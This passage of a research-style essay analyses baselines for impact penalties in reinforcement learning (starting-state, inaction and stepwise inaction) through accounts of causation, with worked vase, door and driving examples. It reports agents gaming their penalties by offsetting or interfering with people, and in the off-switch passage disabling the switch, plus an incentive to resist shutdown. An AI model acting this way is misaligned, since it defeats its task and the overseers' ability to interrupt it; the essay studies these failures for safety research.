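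Agents did much worse on boards with "spawners", which create new living cells at random. Penalties piled up soon after each episode began and outweighed the reward for the task. In an otherwise empty region, the agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them make new patterns. This was itself a drastic change, but it reduced the penalty because fewer cells would then drift from their starting condition. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also reports interference, by an agent that blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and notes that this baseline can penalize even the movement of a clock's hands.

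Most later work avoids the baseline for this reason. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, report that recent methods mainly compare the present with some form of inaction, and Marklund and colleagues describe the field the same way in 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state because it penalizes changes that the agent's action did not cause. However, *Focused Skill Discovery* used the starting-state baseline in 2025.

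Penalizing any change is reasonable to a degree, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to do harm than good. Lindner and colleagues treat this as the assumption behind impact penalties in general. But people arrange processes as well as objects. A sushi restaurant runs a belt so that customers will eat what is on it, and an agent that keeps the dishes where they were defeats that purpose.

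### The omission defence

A defender of the baseline could say that the agent in the restaurant is partly responsible for the human eating the dish, because it could have taken the dish off the belt and didn't. The eating depends on that omission, and Hall accepts omissions as causes in the dependence sense. On this view, the starting-state penalty does measure dependence, but it compares what happened with the agent keeping everything as it was, rather than with a noop. This also fits the case with the idle backup. The agent could have lifted the vase off the belt instead of smashing it, and the vase would then still be whole, which matches a penalty of 1 at every step.

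The bystander case refutes the defence. The agent could not have saved the vase, yet it receives a penalty of 2. If the vase were within its reach, the breakage would depend on the agent's failure to act, but the penalty would still be 2. A designer could penalise the agent only for changes it could have stopped. But that requires a model of what the agent could have done, and the baseline's main practical attraction was that it didn't need one.

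Suppose the designer adds the rule anyway. Beebee (2004) shows that if an omission counts as a cause whenever the outcome would not have occurred without it, each of us causes indefinitely many events all over the world simply by not preventing them. An agent would likewise be penalized for every meal eaten and every door closed that it could have prevented, so it would have a reason to prevent them. A more capable agent could prevent more events, so the incentive to interfere would grow with its abilities.

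People are far more selective about which omissions they count as causes. In one of Beebee's examples, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die. We say Flora's failure to water the orchids killed them, but we don't say the same of the other neighbours' failure, though any of them could have saved the plants. Beebee argues that we pick out omissions that are abnormal or that violate some norm, such as a moral or legal duty. She denies that any omission is a cause, partly because she thinks facts about causation should not depend on such norms. She also considers counting only omitted acts that could easily have happened, but objects that there is no sensible way to say how easily.

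Even a precise answer would not help in the restaurant, where the agent can take the dish without going out of its way. Catching a vase and taking someone's lunch may be equally easy, but people want the vase to stay whole and the lunch to be eaten. A designer who relies on the omission defence therefore has to list the changes that the agent has a duty to stop. Impact penalties were supposed to make much the same kind of list unnecessary.

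## The inaction baseline: dependence on everything the agent has done

A designer can remove the incentive to take the sushi off the belt by letting the belt run in the baseline too. The inaction baseline is the state that would now obtain had the agent done nothing since the start:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾

The superscript gives the step from which the agent does nothing. To find sₜ⁽⁰⁾, a programmer copies the starting state and advances the copy t steps, replacing each of the agent's actions with a noop. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator of each environment for this. In the restaurant, the human eats the dish in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for it. All the penalties they tried with this baseline scored close to the optimum there.

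The baseline is meant to be what happens by default, which need not be good or even safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human. If the agent then does nothing, the car will probably crash. The baseline therefore includes a crashed car, and a measure that counts every difference from the baseline penalizes an agent that drives safely, at every step, because the car is intact.

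### Doing nothing and never being switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose a slightly different alternative, a world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the system on. In their set-up, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it does not. One of the penalties they propose is the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any state of the world:

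R = max |P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X)|

Here w is a coarse description of the world, made up of millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without affecting some of them.

Unlike the noop version, Armstrong and Levinstein's version counts the effects of the AI merely being switched on. For example, people may change their plans because an AI is running in the building, even if it never acts. These effects cancel out in the noop version because the AI is there in both worlds. To keep them small, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is active.

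Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline also depends on what people would do next. If the signal failed, the engineers would probably try again, and the baseline world would soon contain an AI too. They acknowledge this in a footnote. The noop version has the same problem outside a grid world, because if a robot did nothing for a week, its owner would have it repaired.

The probabilities also differ. P(w | ¬X) is the probability of w given that the signal failed, and that failure can be evidence about things the AI cannot influence. If the gas blocked the signal mainly on hot days, ¬X would be evidence of a hot day, and the weather would add to the penalty. Hall's definition of dependence excludes this kind of reasoning from an event back to its causes. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that a causal comparison may be preferable but use conditional probability for simplicity. Noops avoid this problem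 because the programmer sets the agent's actions directly.

### The five cases

The table uses the plain vase measure and k = 3, as before.

| Case | V as it happened | V in the baseline | Penalty after steps 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Idle backup | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 3 |
| Removed safeguard | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 2 |
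| Standing by | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Delayed effect | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

The papers on impact penalties do not classify this baseline as measuring dependence or production, but these results match dependence. In the idle backup case, the agent is penalized only until the belt would have broken the vase, so the total penalty is k. Removing the net incurs the same penalty as putting the vase on the belt.

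The agent receives no penalty for standing by because it does nothing in the baseline too. The formula therefore leaves out dependence on omissions, a kind of dependence Hall accepts. It also discourages rescue. If the agent catches the vase, the vase is whole in the present but broken from step 4 in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty of 2. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the catch.

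Hall's test removes one event, whereas this baseline removes everything the agent has done, which could be hundreds of actions over a day. His account allows this because he says dependence can hold between facts of any kind. We can ask whether the vase would have broken if the agent had not behaved as it did.

An outcome can depend on everything the agent has done without depending on any single action. Suppose the agent loosens the bracket of a shelf and then, just before the shelf falls, smashes the vase standing on it. Without the blow, the vase would have broken when the shelf fell, and without the loosening, the blow would still have broken it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done neither, so the agent is penalized at every step after the blow and cannot avoid the penalty by setting up a second cause of the same damage.

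### Offsetting in the Vase environment

The reverse can also happen, when two actions each make a difference but cancel each other out. Krakovna and colleagues built the Vase environment to show how an agent can exploit this. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and loses no reward by moving. The episode lasts 20 steps.

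The plain vase measure, without discounting, illustrates the incentive. Suppose the belt would break the vase at step 4, and the agent takes the vase off at step 1 and collects the reward of 50. Until step 4 the vase is whole in both the baseline and the actual world, so there is no penalty. From then on it is broken in the baseline and whole in the actual world. If the agent does nothing more, it incurs a penalty of β at each of the remaining 17 steps and finishes with 50 − 17β. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt at step 2, and the vase breaks at step 5, the two worlds differ only at step 4, so the agent finishes with 50 − β.

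Putting the vase back is better than staying put for any positive β. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the results of its own task to lower the penalty. Increasing β makes the problem worse, because once β exceeds 50/17 (about 2.9), an agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone does worse than one that never moves.

In the experiment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Whether agents with the inaction baseline offset depended on the deviation measure:

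| Deviation measure | Discounted? | Changes counted | Did the agent offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Unreachability | No | Not applicable | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses only | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses and gains | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | Losses only | No |
| Relative reachability | No | Losses and gains | Yes |
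| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses only | Some of the time |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses and gains | Yes |

With discounting, a state counts as partly lost if it takes longer to reach. After the rescue, the agent would need a few steps to break the vase, so states with a broken vase are slightly further away than they are from the baseline. The agent is penalized for this small loss at every step. Without discounting, a state counts as lost only if the agent can't reach it at all, and an agent with a whole vase can still break it. It has therefore lost nothing and has nothing to offset. But it has gained access to states with a whole vase, which can't be reached from the baseline, so it is penalized again if the measure counts gains. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to probable convergence issues, meaning that the learned values may not have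 settled.

The apparent fix, dropping the discount and counting only losses, can fail in another environment, where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every version of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses. It left the switch alone when gains counted too. Undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, but it had already failed in Box. With this baseline, none of the eight measures in the table gave the desired behaviour in all four environments. The off-switch result may depend on the details of the environment, since Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in a similar one where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

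The difference between dependence and production explains what goes wrong. Once the agent has put the vase back on the belt and the vase has broken, its condition no longer depends on the agent's conduct as a whole, because the belt would have broken it anyway. The dependence penalty falls to zero, as it should. But by Hall's analysis, putting the vase back helped to produce the breakage, just as in the delayed effect case. A production penalty for breakages would be zero after the rescue and would rise when the returned vase broke, so it would give the agent a reason not to put the vase back.

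Hall describes a case where actions cancel out. Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips on the way and arrives too late. The breaking of the window depends on the trip, and the trip depends on the run, but the window would also have broken if Billy had stayed where he was. Hall says we would not hold Billy responsible for the breaking on the grounds that he ran. An inaction baseline would not penalize Billy for the window, which seems right, since he did not produce the breaking. It also does not penalize the robot that puts the vase back, although that robot did produce the breaking of the vase.

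Some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The vase stays whole in the inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the latest action with inaction, which removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt but also the incentive to close the door.

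Lindner and colleagues judge offsetting by how it relates to the task. They consider it desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as the open door, and undesirable when it undoes a result the task was set to achieve, such as the rescued vase. A production penalty for breakages would also distinguish these two examples, because closing the door breaks nothing.

Another remedy is to reward the agent at every step while the vase is safe. If this reward is larger than β, the agent does better to leave the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues discuss this proposal, which they credit to the 2020 paper, and raise several objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept other side effects. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off,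 because the rewards would stop.

Offsetting becomes more dangerous as time passes. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions based on it.

### Other people's reactions

In the baseline world the agent does nothing, so anything people do differently because of its actions adds to its penalty. For example, a robot sweeping a hall might make so much noise that the annoyed owner throws a vase at it. Or the caretaker might see that the hall is clean and go home, leaving nobody to catch a vase that rolls off a shelf. Neither vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the penalty counts both.

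The robot helped to produce only the first breakage, through the noise and the owner's anger. In the second, its sweeping removed a safeguard. Most people would probably blame the owner for the first breakage, but neither dependence nor production supports that judgement, since a chain of events can run through somebody's decision. Wainwright and Eckersley acknowledge this problem when they introduce their measure of side effects in SafeLife. They write that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, including for interactions with other agents, and leave this outside the scope of their paper.

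The formal test for interference does not detect this problem because it leaves out the task reward, and with this baseline doing nothing always gives a penalty of zero. But an agent with a task can lower its penalty by controlling how people respond, for example by locking the owner out while it sweeps.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry about reactions on a larger scale. The mere fact that an AI had acted might be reported, and might affect AI development and economic policy. There might then be no value of the penalty factor that allows a useful action with a small impact, because the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

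They propose an exception for the AI's output. A separate system sends a random message if the AI is off, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message O went out:

R = max |P(w | X, O) − P(w | ¬X, O)|

People read the same words in both worlds, so their reactions to the message cancel out. The agent therefore receives no penalty for a message that persuades them to do something terrible. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the output can still be very dangerous under this scheme. Exempting reactions lets the agent act through people, although penalizing it for their reactions would give it a reason to control them.

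### Expected outcomes and the same luck

So far every action has had only one possible result. If chance plays a part, the inaction baseline is a random variable, and the designer has to decide how to compare it with the present.

Suppose there are two shelves, with a vase on the left one, and a coin toss will decide which shelf falls. The agent moves the vase to the right shelf before the toss.

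| Toss | Shelf that falls | V if the agent does nothing | V after the move | Penalty with the same toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The vase has a 50% chance of breaking whether or not the agent acts, so a penalty on the difference between expected outcomes is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. A penalty that compares what happened with what would have happened on the same toss is 1, whichever way the coin lands. If this second penalty counts only losses, it is 1 after tails and 0 after heads.

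Only the comparison with the same toss measures Hall's dependence on a particular event. After tails, the vase is broken, and it would have been whole if the agent had left it alone. Hall assumes deterministic laws, and holding the toss fixed makes the example deterministic. Comparing expected outcomes measures something weaker, namely whether the agent's conduct changed the probability of a breakage.

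Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares probabilities, and *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for single actions, subtracting the discounted distribution of future events under a reference from the distribution under the action. The difference is positive for events that the action makes more likely and negative for events that it makes less likely. It would be zero for the breaking of the vase in the two-shelf example.

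Krakovna and colleagues argue for the same-luck comparison in the supplement to their 2020 paper. In their example, the agent is in a room and does nothing. A human walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. An average over the possible outcomes is the wrong baseline for this, as we can check with the plain measure. The average of V without the agent's involvement is 0.9. If the agent does nothing, its penalty is 0.9 when the vase breaks and 0.1 when it does not, an average of 0.18. If it keeps the human out, the vase is always whole and the penalty is only 0.1, so the agent has a reason to interfere.

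They suggest conditioning on the *random seed*, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. Running the simulator again with the same seed reproduces those events. An idle agent then receives no penalty in any case. An agent that keeps the human out receives a penalty of 1 in the 10% of cases where the vase would have broken, or 0.1 on average, so doing nothing is best. But Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

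The same difficulty arises in medicine. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) penalize a treatment policy according to how often a patient does worse than they would have under a reference treatment. In their invented example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms the patient in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

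No data set contains both outcomes for one patient, so Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation between them. This correlation cannot be estimated from the data, and they recommend trying a range of values. The same problem arises with the shelves. In records of many vases, half of those the agent moved would have broken, and so would half of those it left alone. The records would look the same if the toss decided whether both shelves fell or neither did, and in that case moving the vase would never have made any difference.

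Chaotic environments are a problem for the same-luck comparison. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and she wins. The result depended on the breakfast, so a same-luck penalty would count the result against the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor effects could have swung the vote. They prefer to count only changes that somebody could have predicted.

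Almost every action is like that breakfast because it affects the weather. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can eventually change which people are born. Lindner and colleagues argue that if such differences count, every action carries a heavy penalty and the agent does nothing. Lowering the penalty enough for the agent to act may also permit real side effects. Predicting less would help, because an AI that cannot foresee the consequences of the breakfast will assign the election nearly the same odds with or without it. But Lindner and colleagues reject this solution because an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects.

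Because SafeLife's world is chaotic, its side-effect score compares frequencies over many states instead of single outcomes. Wainwright and Eckersley run each level once with the agent's actions and once without any, then take 1,000 successive states from each run, starting when the episode ended. From these they work out how often each type of cell appears at each place. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two sets of frequencies, roughly the least shifting needed to turn one pattern into the other. A random pattern that grows back after the agent disturbs it should add little to the score, while a fragile pattern that never recovers adds more.

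The score therefore measures how much the long-run pattern depends on everything the agent did, but it does not determine whether any particular cell would have lived. In levels with random growth, the score is only an estimate. Even two runs in which the agent does nothing differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and halving that error requires four times as many samples.

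## The stepwise inaction baseline: dependence on one action at a time

An agent with the inaction baseline has a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, because it keeps paying for the rescue until the vase breaks. To remove this incentive, Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's latest action with a noop:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

As before, the superscript gives the step from which the agent does nothing. To compute the baseline, a programmer takes the state just before the agent's latest action, which includes the effects of its earlier actions, and advances the world by one noop. In a room where only the agent moves, the noop changes nothing, so the baseline is the previous state.

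Turner and colleagues prefer this baseline because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopted it in 2025 for the same reasons.

### Delayed effects and rollouts

On its own, the one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both the present state and the baseline, so the penalty is 0. At the next step, the baseline branches off from a state where the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, where a broken vase is the default outcome by the time it reaches the ground.

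The remedy is to compare two inaction rollouts, one starting from the present state and the other from the baseline. Each rollout is the predicted course of events if the agent does nothing from then on. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which misses effects that arrive after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every step, using what they call the *rollout value*:

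RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γʲ Vⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of V after j noops from state s, and the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so a vase that stays whole forever has a rollout value of 1 and a broken vase has a rollout value of 0. If the vase is whole in the first k states of the rollout and broken from then on, the rollout value is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵏ

With the plain vase measure, the penalty for the latest action is |RV(s′ₜ) − RV(sₜ)|.

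In a deterministic world, the rollout value can be computed recursively as RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)), where I(s) is the state one noop after s. Krakovna and colleagues print this equation with the factor 1 − γ on both terms, which does not follow from their sum. With γ = 0.99, the printed version would give a vase that stays whole a rollout value of about 0.01 instead of 1.

### The five cases

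The last column of the table uses γ = 0.99 and k = 2, the delay in Krakovna and colleagues' example of a vase on a belt. The agent acts once and then does nothing, so its total penalty is the penalty for that one action.

| Case | RV in the baseline | RV after the action | Penalty | Penalty for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 − γᵏ | 1 − γᵏ | 0 | 0 |
| Idle backup | 1 − γᵏ | 0 | 1 − γᵏ | 0.0199 |
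| Removed safeguard | 1 | 1 − γᵏ | γᵏ | 0.9801 |
| Standing by | 1 − γᵏ | 1 − γᵏ | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed effect | 1 | 1 − γᵏ | γᵏ | 0.9801 |

Without the belt, the penalty for smashing the vase would be 1. With the belt running, it is 0.0199, although the blow and the shards are the same. The penalty changes with what would have happened otherwise, so it measures dependence. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Krakovna and colleagues discuss the baseline in these terms, but the result follows from the formula.

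For an agent that acts only once, at the start, this is the same dependence that the inaction baseline measures. In the idle backup case, the inaction baseline gives a penalty of 1 at each of k steps. If we multiply those penalties by the weights in the rollout value and add them up, we get 1 − γᵏ, which the rollout applies as a single penalty. The two baselines differ when the agent acts again.

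The agent receives the same penalty for taking away the net as for putting the vase on the belt. This holds for any γ because V takes the same values in both cases.

Changing γ does affect how the formula treats immediate and delayed breakages. The next table keeps k = 2 and compares the formula with a production penalty of 1 for each vase the agent breaks.

| Case | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | Production penalty |
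|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.0199 | 1 |
| Delayed effect | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| Removed safeguard | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.9801 | 0 |

For any given delay, the penalties for smashing the doomed vase and for putting a safe vase on the belt add up to 1, since (1 − γᵏ) + γᵏ = 1. The agent produces the breakage in both cases, so the production penalties add up to 2, and no discount can make both penalties match them. A designer might reasonably discount later breakages, which would reduce the production penalty for putting the safe vase on the belt to γᵏ, but the production penalty for smashing the doomed vase would still be 1.

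As γ approaches 0, only the state right after the action counts, so for immediate effects the formula gives results close to those of a production measure. The penalty is nearly 1 for smashing the doomed vase and almost 0 for removing the net. But it is also almost 0 for putting a safe vase on the belt, so an agent could do any amount of damage with almost no penalty as long as the damage came a few steps later. As γ approaches 1, the penalties approach the values a dependence measure would give for the final breakage, which are 0 for the idle backup and 1 for the other two cases.

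### What the baseline shares with production

Because the stepwise baseline branches off from the actual state, a backup cause counts only if it is still in place when the agent acts. Suppose another robot is about to smash the vase with a hammer. The agent picks up the hammer first, the other robot leaves, and the agent smashes the vase. In the inaction baseline, the other robot breaks the vase, so the agent is penalized at most for a difference in timing. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the full penalty of 1 for the blow, because by then nothing else threatens the vase. A production penalty would also be 1.

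The stepwise baseline tests the agent's latest action in nearly the same way that Hall's test for dependence tests a single event. The blow still receives a penalty of 1 because the breaking of the vase depends on it at that moment, even though the breaking does not depend on the agent's actions taken as a whole.

Penalizing each action only once also brings the baseline closer to measuring what the agent produced. In the example used for offsetting, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, where it would have broken three steps later. With the stepwise baseline and a measure that counts gains as well as losses, the penalty for the rescue is γ³β, or about 0.97β, and leaving the vase alone afterwards adds no penalty. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks after another three steps, the penalty increases by another 0.97β. The agent ends up with 50 − 0.97β if it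 leaves the vase alone and 50 − 1.94β if it offsets. The rescue is worthwhile for β up to about 51.5, compared with about 2.9 under the inaction baseline.

This is consistent with the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, in which all eight versions of the penalty they tried in the Vase environment did well with the stepwise baseline. A production penalty for breakages would also discourage the agent from putting the vase back.

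The same property changes how the agent is penalized for other people's reactions. Suppose a robot moves a table and the owner rearranges the rest of the furniture around it. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for the whole new arrangement at every step, so it has a reason to restore the old one. With the stepwise baseline, when the robot moves the table, it is penalized for whatever reaction the rollout predicts, and the new arrangement then becomes part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues intended this. They say the baseline assumes that people and other processes around the agent keep adjusting to what it does.

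In a deterministic world, the penalty for doing nothing is always 0, because after a noop the present state is the same as the baseline. For Hall, an omission cannot produce anything, so a production penalty would also be 0. But the stepwise formula gives 0 whatever the agent's job is and whatever harm is coming.

### Dependence link by link

David Lewis introduced chains of dependence to handle cases like the hammer example. On his account, as Baltimore (2011) states it, one event causes another if a chain of dependences connects them. Whether the vase breaks does not depend on whether the agent picks up the hammer, because the other robot would have broken the vase anyway. But the blow depends on the agent picking up the hammer, and the breaking depends on the blow, so by Lewis's definition picking up the hammer is a cause of the breaking.

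The stepwise baseline resembles this account because it breaks a long history into short stretches and tests each one starting from the actual state at that point. It also shares the account's main weakness. When the vase is already riding towards the drop, the final breakage does not depend on any stage of the agent's swing, so no chain of dependence connects the two. For the same reason, the stepwise penalty for the blow is small if the drop is near.

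The two approaches differ in how they combine the links. Lewis joins them, so an early event can count as a cause because of what it led to. The stepwise penalties are only added together, and each is calculated as if the agent would never act again. If the agent picked up the hammer and then did nothing, the vase would be safe, so picking up the hammer carries no penalty if only losses count. If gains count too, it is penalized as a rescue.

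Adding the penalties for separate actions sometimes works well. Suppose the agent loosens a shelf's bracket, so that the shelf would fall ten steps later, and one step after the loosening it smashes the vase standing on the shelf. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for loosening the bracket is γ¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the penalty for the blow is 1 − γ⁹, or about 0.086. The total is about 0.99, roughly the penalty for breaking one vase.

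Adding up the penalties for each step also avoids a problem that Hall finds in chains of dependence. When Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window and trips on the way, a chain of dependence makes his run count as a cause of the breaking. Under the stepwise formula, his first stride would incur no penalty, because Suzy would break the window whether he stopped after that stride or had never moved.

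### The open door

The sum can also include a penalty for damage that never happens. In the open front door example, the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door on its way to the store.

Suppose the wind breaks the vase one step after the door opens. When the agent opens the door, the vase is whole in the first state of the rollout from the present state and broken in every later one, so the rollout's value is 1 − γ = 0.01. In the baseline, the door stays shut and the rollout's value is 1. The penalty for opening the door is therefore 0.99. The agent then either leaves the door open or closes it behind itself.

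| What the agent does next | Penalty for opening | Penalty for the next action | What happens to the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 0.99 | 0 | It breaks |
| Closes the door, only losses count | 0.99 | 0 | It stays whole |
| Closes the door, gains count too | 0.99 | 1 | It stays whole |

The agent incurs a penalty of 0.99 for the vase whether or not it breaks. If only losses count, the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. If gains count too, closing the door has the highest penalty of any option, because once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline and closing the door prevents that.

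If the agent leaves the door open, this is another case of a removed safeguard. The breakage depends on the agent opening the door, but the wind produces it. If the agent closes the door, nothing breaks, but the agent still receives a penalty of 0.99. In that case, the formula measures how much a predicted breakage depends on the latest action, under the false assumption that the agent will do nothing further. It therefore measures neither actual dependence nor production.

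Krakovna and colleagues' argument that the agent does not cause what happens by default fails for the stepwise baseline, even if "cause" means dependence. Once the agent has opened the door, the vase breaks by default, and its breaking depends on the agent having opened the door.

The penalty also depends on how finely the designer divides behaviour into actions. If a single action took the agent through the door and shut it, the vase would be safe in both rollouts and the penalty would be 0. If the same behaviour is split into two actions, the penalty is 0.99 or 1.99. Ordinary judgements about causation don't seem to depend on this kind of division. In one of Hall's stories, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot, and the pilot's superiors respond by ordering any available fighter to attack Suzy. The dead pilot was the only one in the area, so nobody comes. Billy's shot both provokes a threat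 to Suzy's mission and removes it, and Hall finds it absurd to count the shot as a cause of the mission's success. It would be odd to judge the threat differently if Billy had provoked it with one shot and removed it with another.

Lindner and colleagues raise a similar objection with the example of jumping. An agent can plan to land safely, but the inaction rollout includes the jump but not the actions needed to land safely. They suggest using a different policy for the rollout, such as the agent's own. An agent that was going to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it. But this works only if the agent later does what the rollout assumed. If the baseline still used noops, an agent that changed its plan outside the house could leave the door open without penalty, because the broken vase would already be in the baseline. The agent would then receive no penalty for the vase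 at either step.

### The winding road

In the door example, the baseline penalizes the agent for harm that does not happen. It can also miss harm that the agent does cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' winding road example, a noop at any point leads to a crash, so the agent can spill coffee without a penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Let C = 1 while the seats are clean and C = 0 once they are stained, and suppose that a crash would spill the coffee too. If a noop leads to a crash k steps later, C has a rollout value of 1 − γᵏ in the baseline and 0 after a spill. The penalty for the spill is therefore 1 − γᵏ, the same as for smashing a vase that is already on the belt. Here the noop itself creates the backup, which is the crash. The penalty shrinks as the bend gets closer, and it is zero if a noop crashes the car at once.

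When the penalty counts gains as well as losses, a careful driver can be penalized more than a careless one. Suppose a noop at any moment crashes the car immediately. An agent that steers without spilling has clean seats in the present state, then crashes at the next noop, so C has a rollout value of 1 − γ, or 0.01. In the baseline it is 0. The careful agent is therefore penalized 0.01 for the clean seats at every step, while an agent that spills the coffee as it steers gets no penalty for the seats, because C is 0 in both its rollout and the baseline.

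The crash never happens, and most of us would say that the agent stained the seats. The agent's movement produced the spill. The stain also depends on the agent if the alternative is careful driving, and fails to only if the alternative is letting go of the wheel. The trouble therefore comes from the choice of alternative, and a dependence penalty with a better one would count the spill. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but note that such an alternative is hard to define without referring to the task. A production penalty would not need an alternative, because the chain of events from the agent's movement to the cup is the same whatever lies round the bend.

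Lindner and colleagues consider unsafe inaction a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which starts doing nothing from whatever state the agent has reached. By contrast, if the agent began in a parked car, the inaction baseline would be that car sitting parked all day with clean seats, and the spill would count in full. Naiff and Goel extend the worry to any task that requires a continuous series of actions and becomes harmful if suddenly interrupted. Surgery and flying a plane are obvious candidates. In such tasks, most side effects are smaller than the disaster a noop would cause, so the stepwise baseline hides them.

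### Looking forward instead of back

Naiff and Goel describe the stepwise baseline from the agent's point of view and call it the *future inaction baseline*. Before acting, the agent compares what would happen if it took an action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. They argue that this replaces counterfactual reasoning with causal reasoning. By their definitions, counterfactual reasoning compares a past event with a world where it did not happen, while causal reasoning compares the possible results of a future event.

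The stepwise baseline is more practical because the agent only has to predict what will happen from the present state. With the inaction baseline, an agent late in the day has to work out what the world would be like if it had done nothing since morning, including how everyone else would have spent the day. The stepwise baseline compares a future in which the agent acts now with one in which it does nothing now, and before the agent acts, neither is contrary to fact because it could still choose either.

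But the formula measures causation as dependence, whether it is applied before or after the action. An agent about to smash a vase on the belt calculates a penalty of 1 − γᵏ, and an observer who runs the same comparison just after the blow gets the same number. Both compare what follows the action with what follows a noop, which is a test for dependence. If "causal" meant production, the agent would have to distinguish taking away the net from putting the vase on the belt, but it calculates γᵏ for both.

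Looking forward also requires the agent to compare two hypothetical futures in which it does nothing after the current step. If it has more work to do, neither future will happen. Someone looking back on the open door doesn't need this hypothetical, because they can see that the agent closed it.

Chance, however, limits what an agent can compare before it acts. In the example with two shelves, we can ask after the coin toss whether this particular vase would have survived if the agent had left it alone. Before the toss, an agent that does not know how the coin will land can compare only the odds. An assessment made in advance therefore tends to measure how much an action changes the probability of an event, rather than whether that particular event depended on the action, though both involve comparison with an alternative.

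### Delayed effects against offsetting

A designer may want agents to clean up after themselves but leave finished work alone. Each inaction baseline achieves only one of these. With the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door but may also put the rescued vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, it leaves the vase alone but has no reason to close the door. Rollouts penalize the agent for an action's delayed effects when it acts, but they don't give it a reason to stop those effects later.

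In the first experiments, by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well in Sushi, Vase and Box. These tasks could not reveal this weakness because none of them requires the agent to set off a delayed harm that it could then prevent. The 2020 paper makes its case against the stepwise baseline with the door example, a worked argument rather than an experiment.

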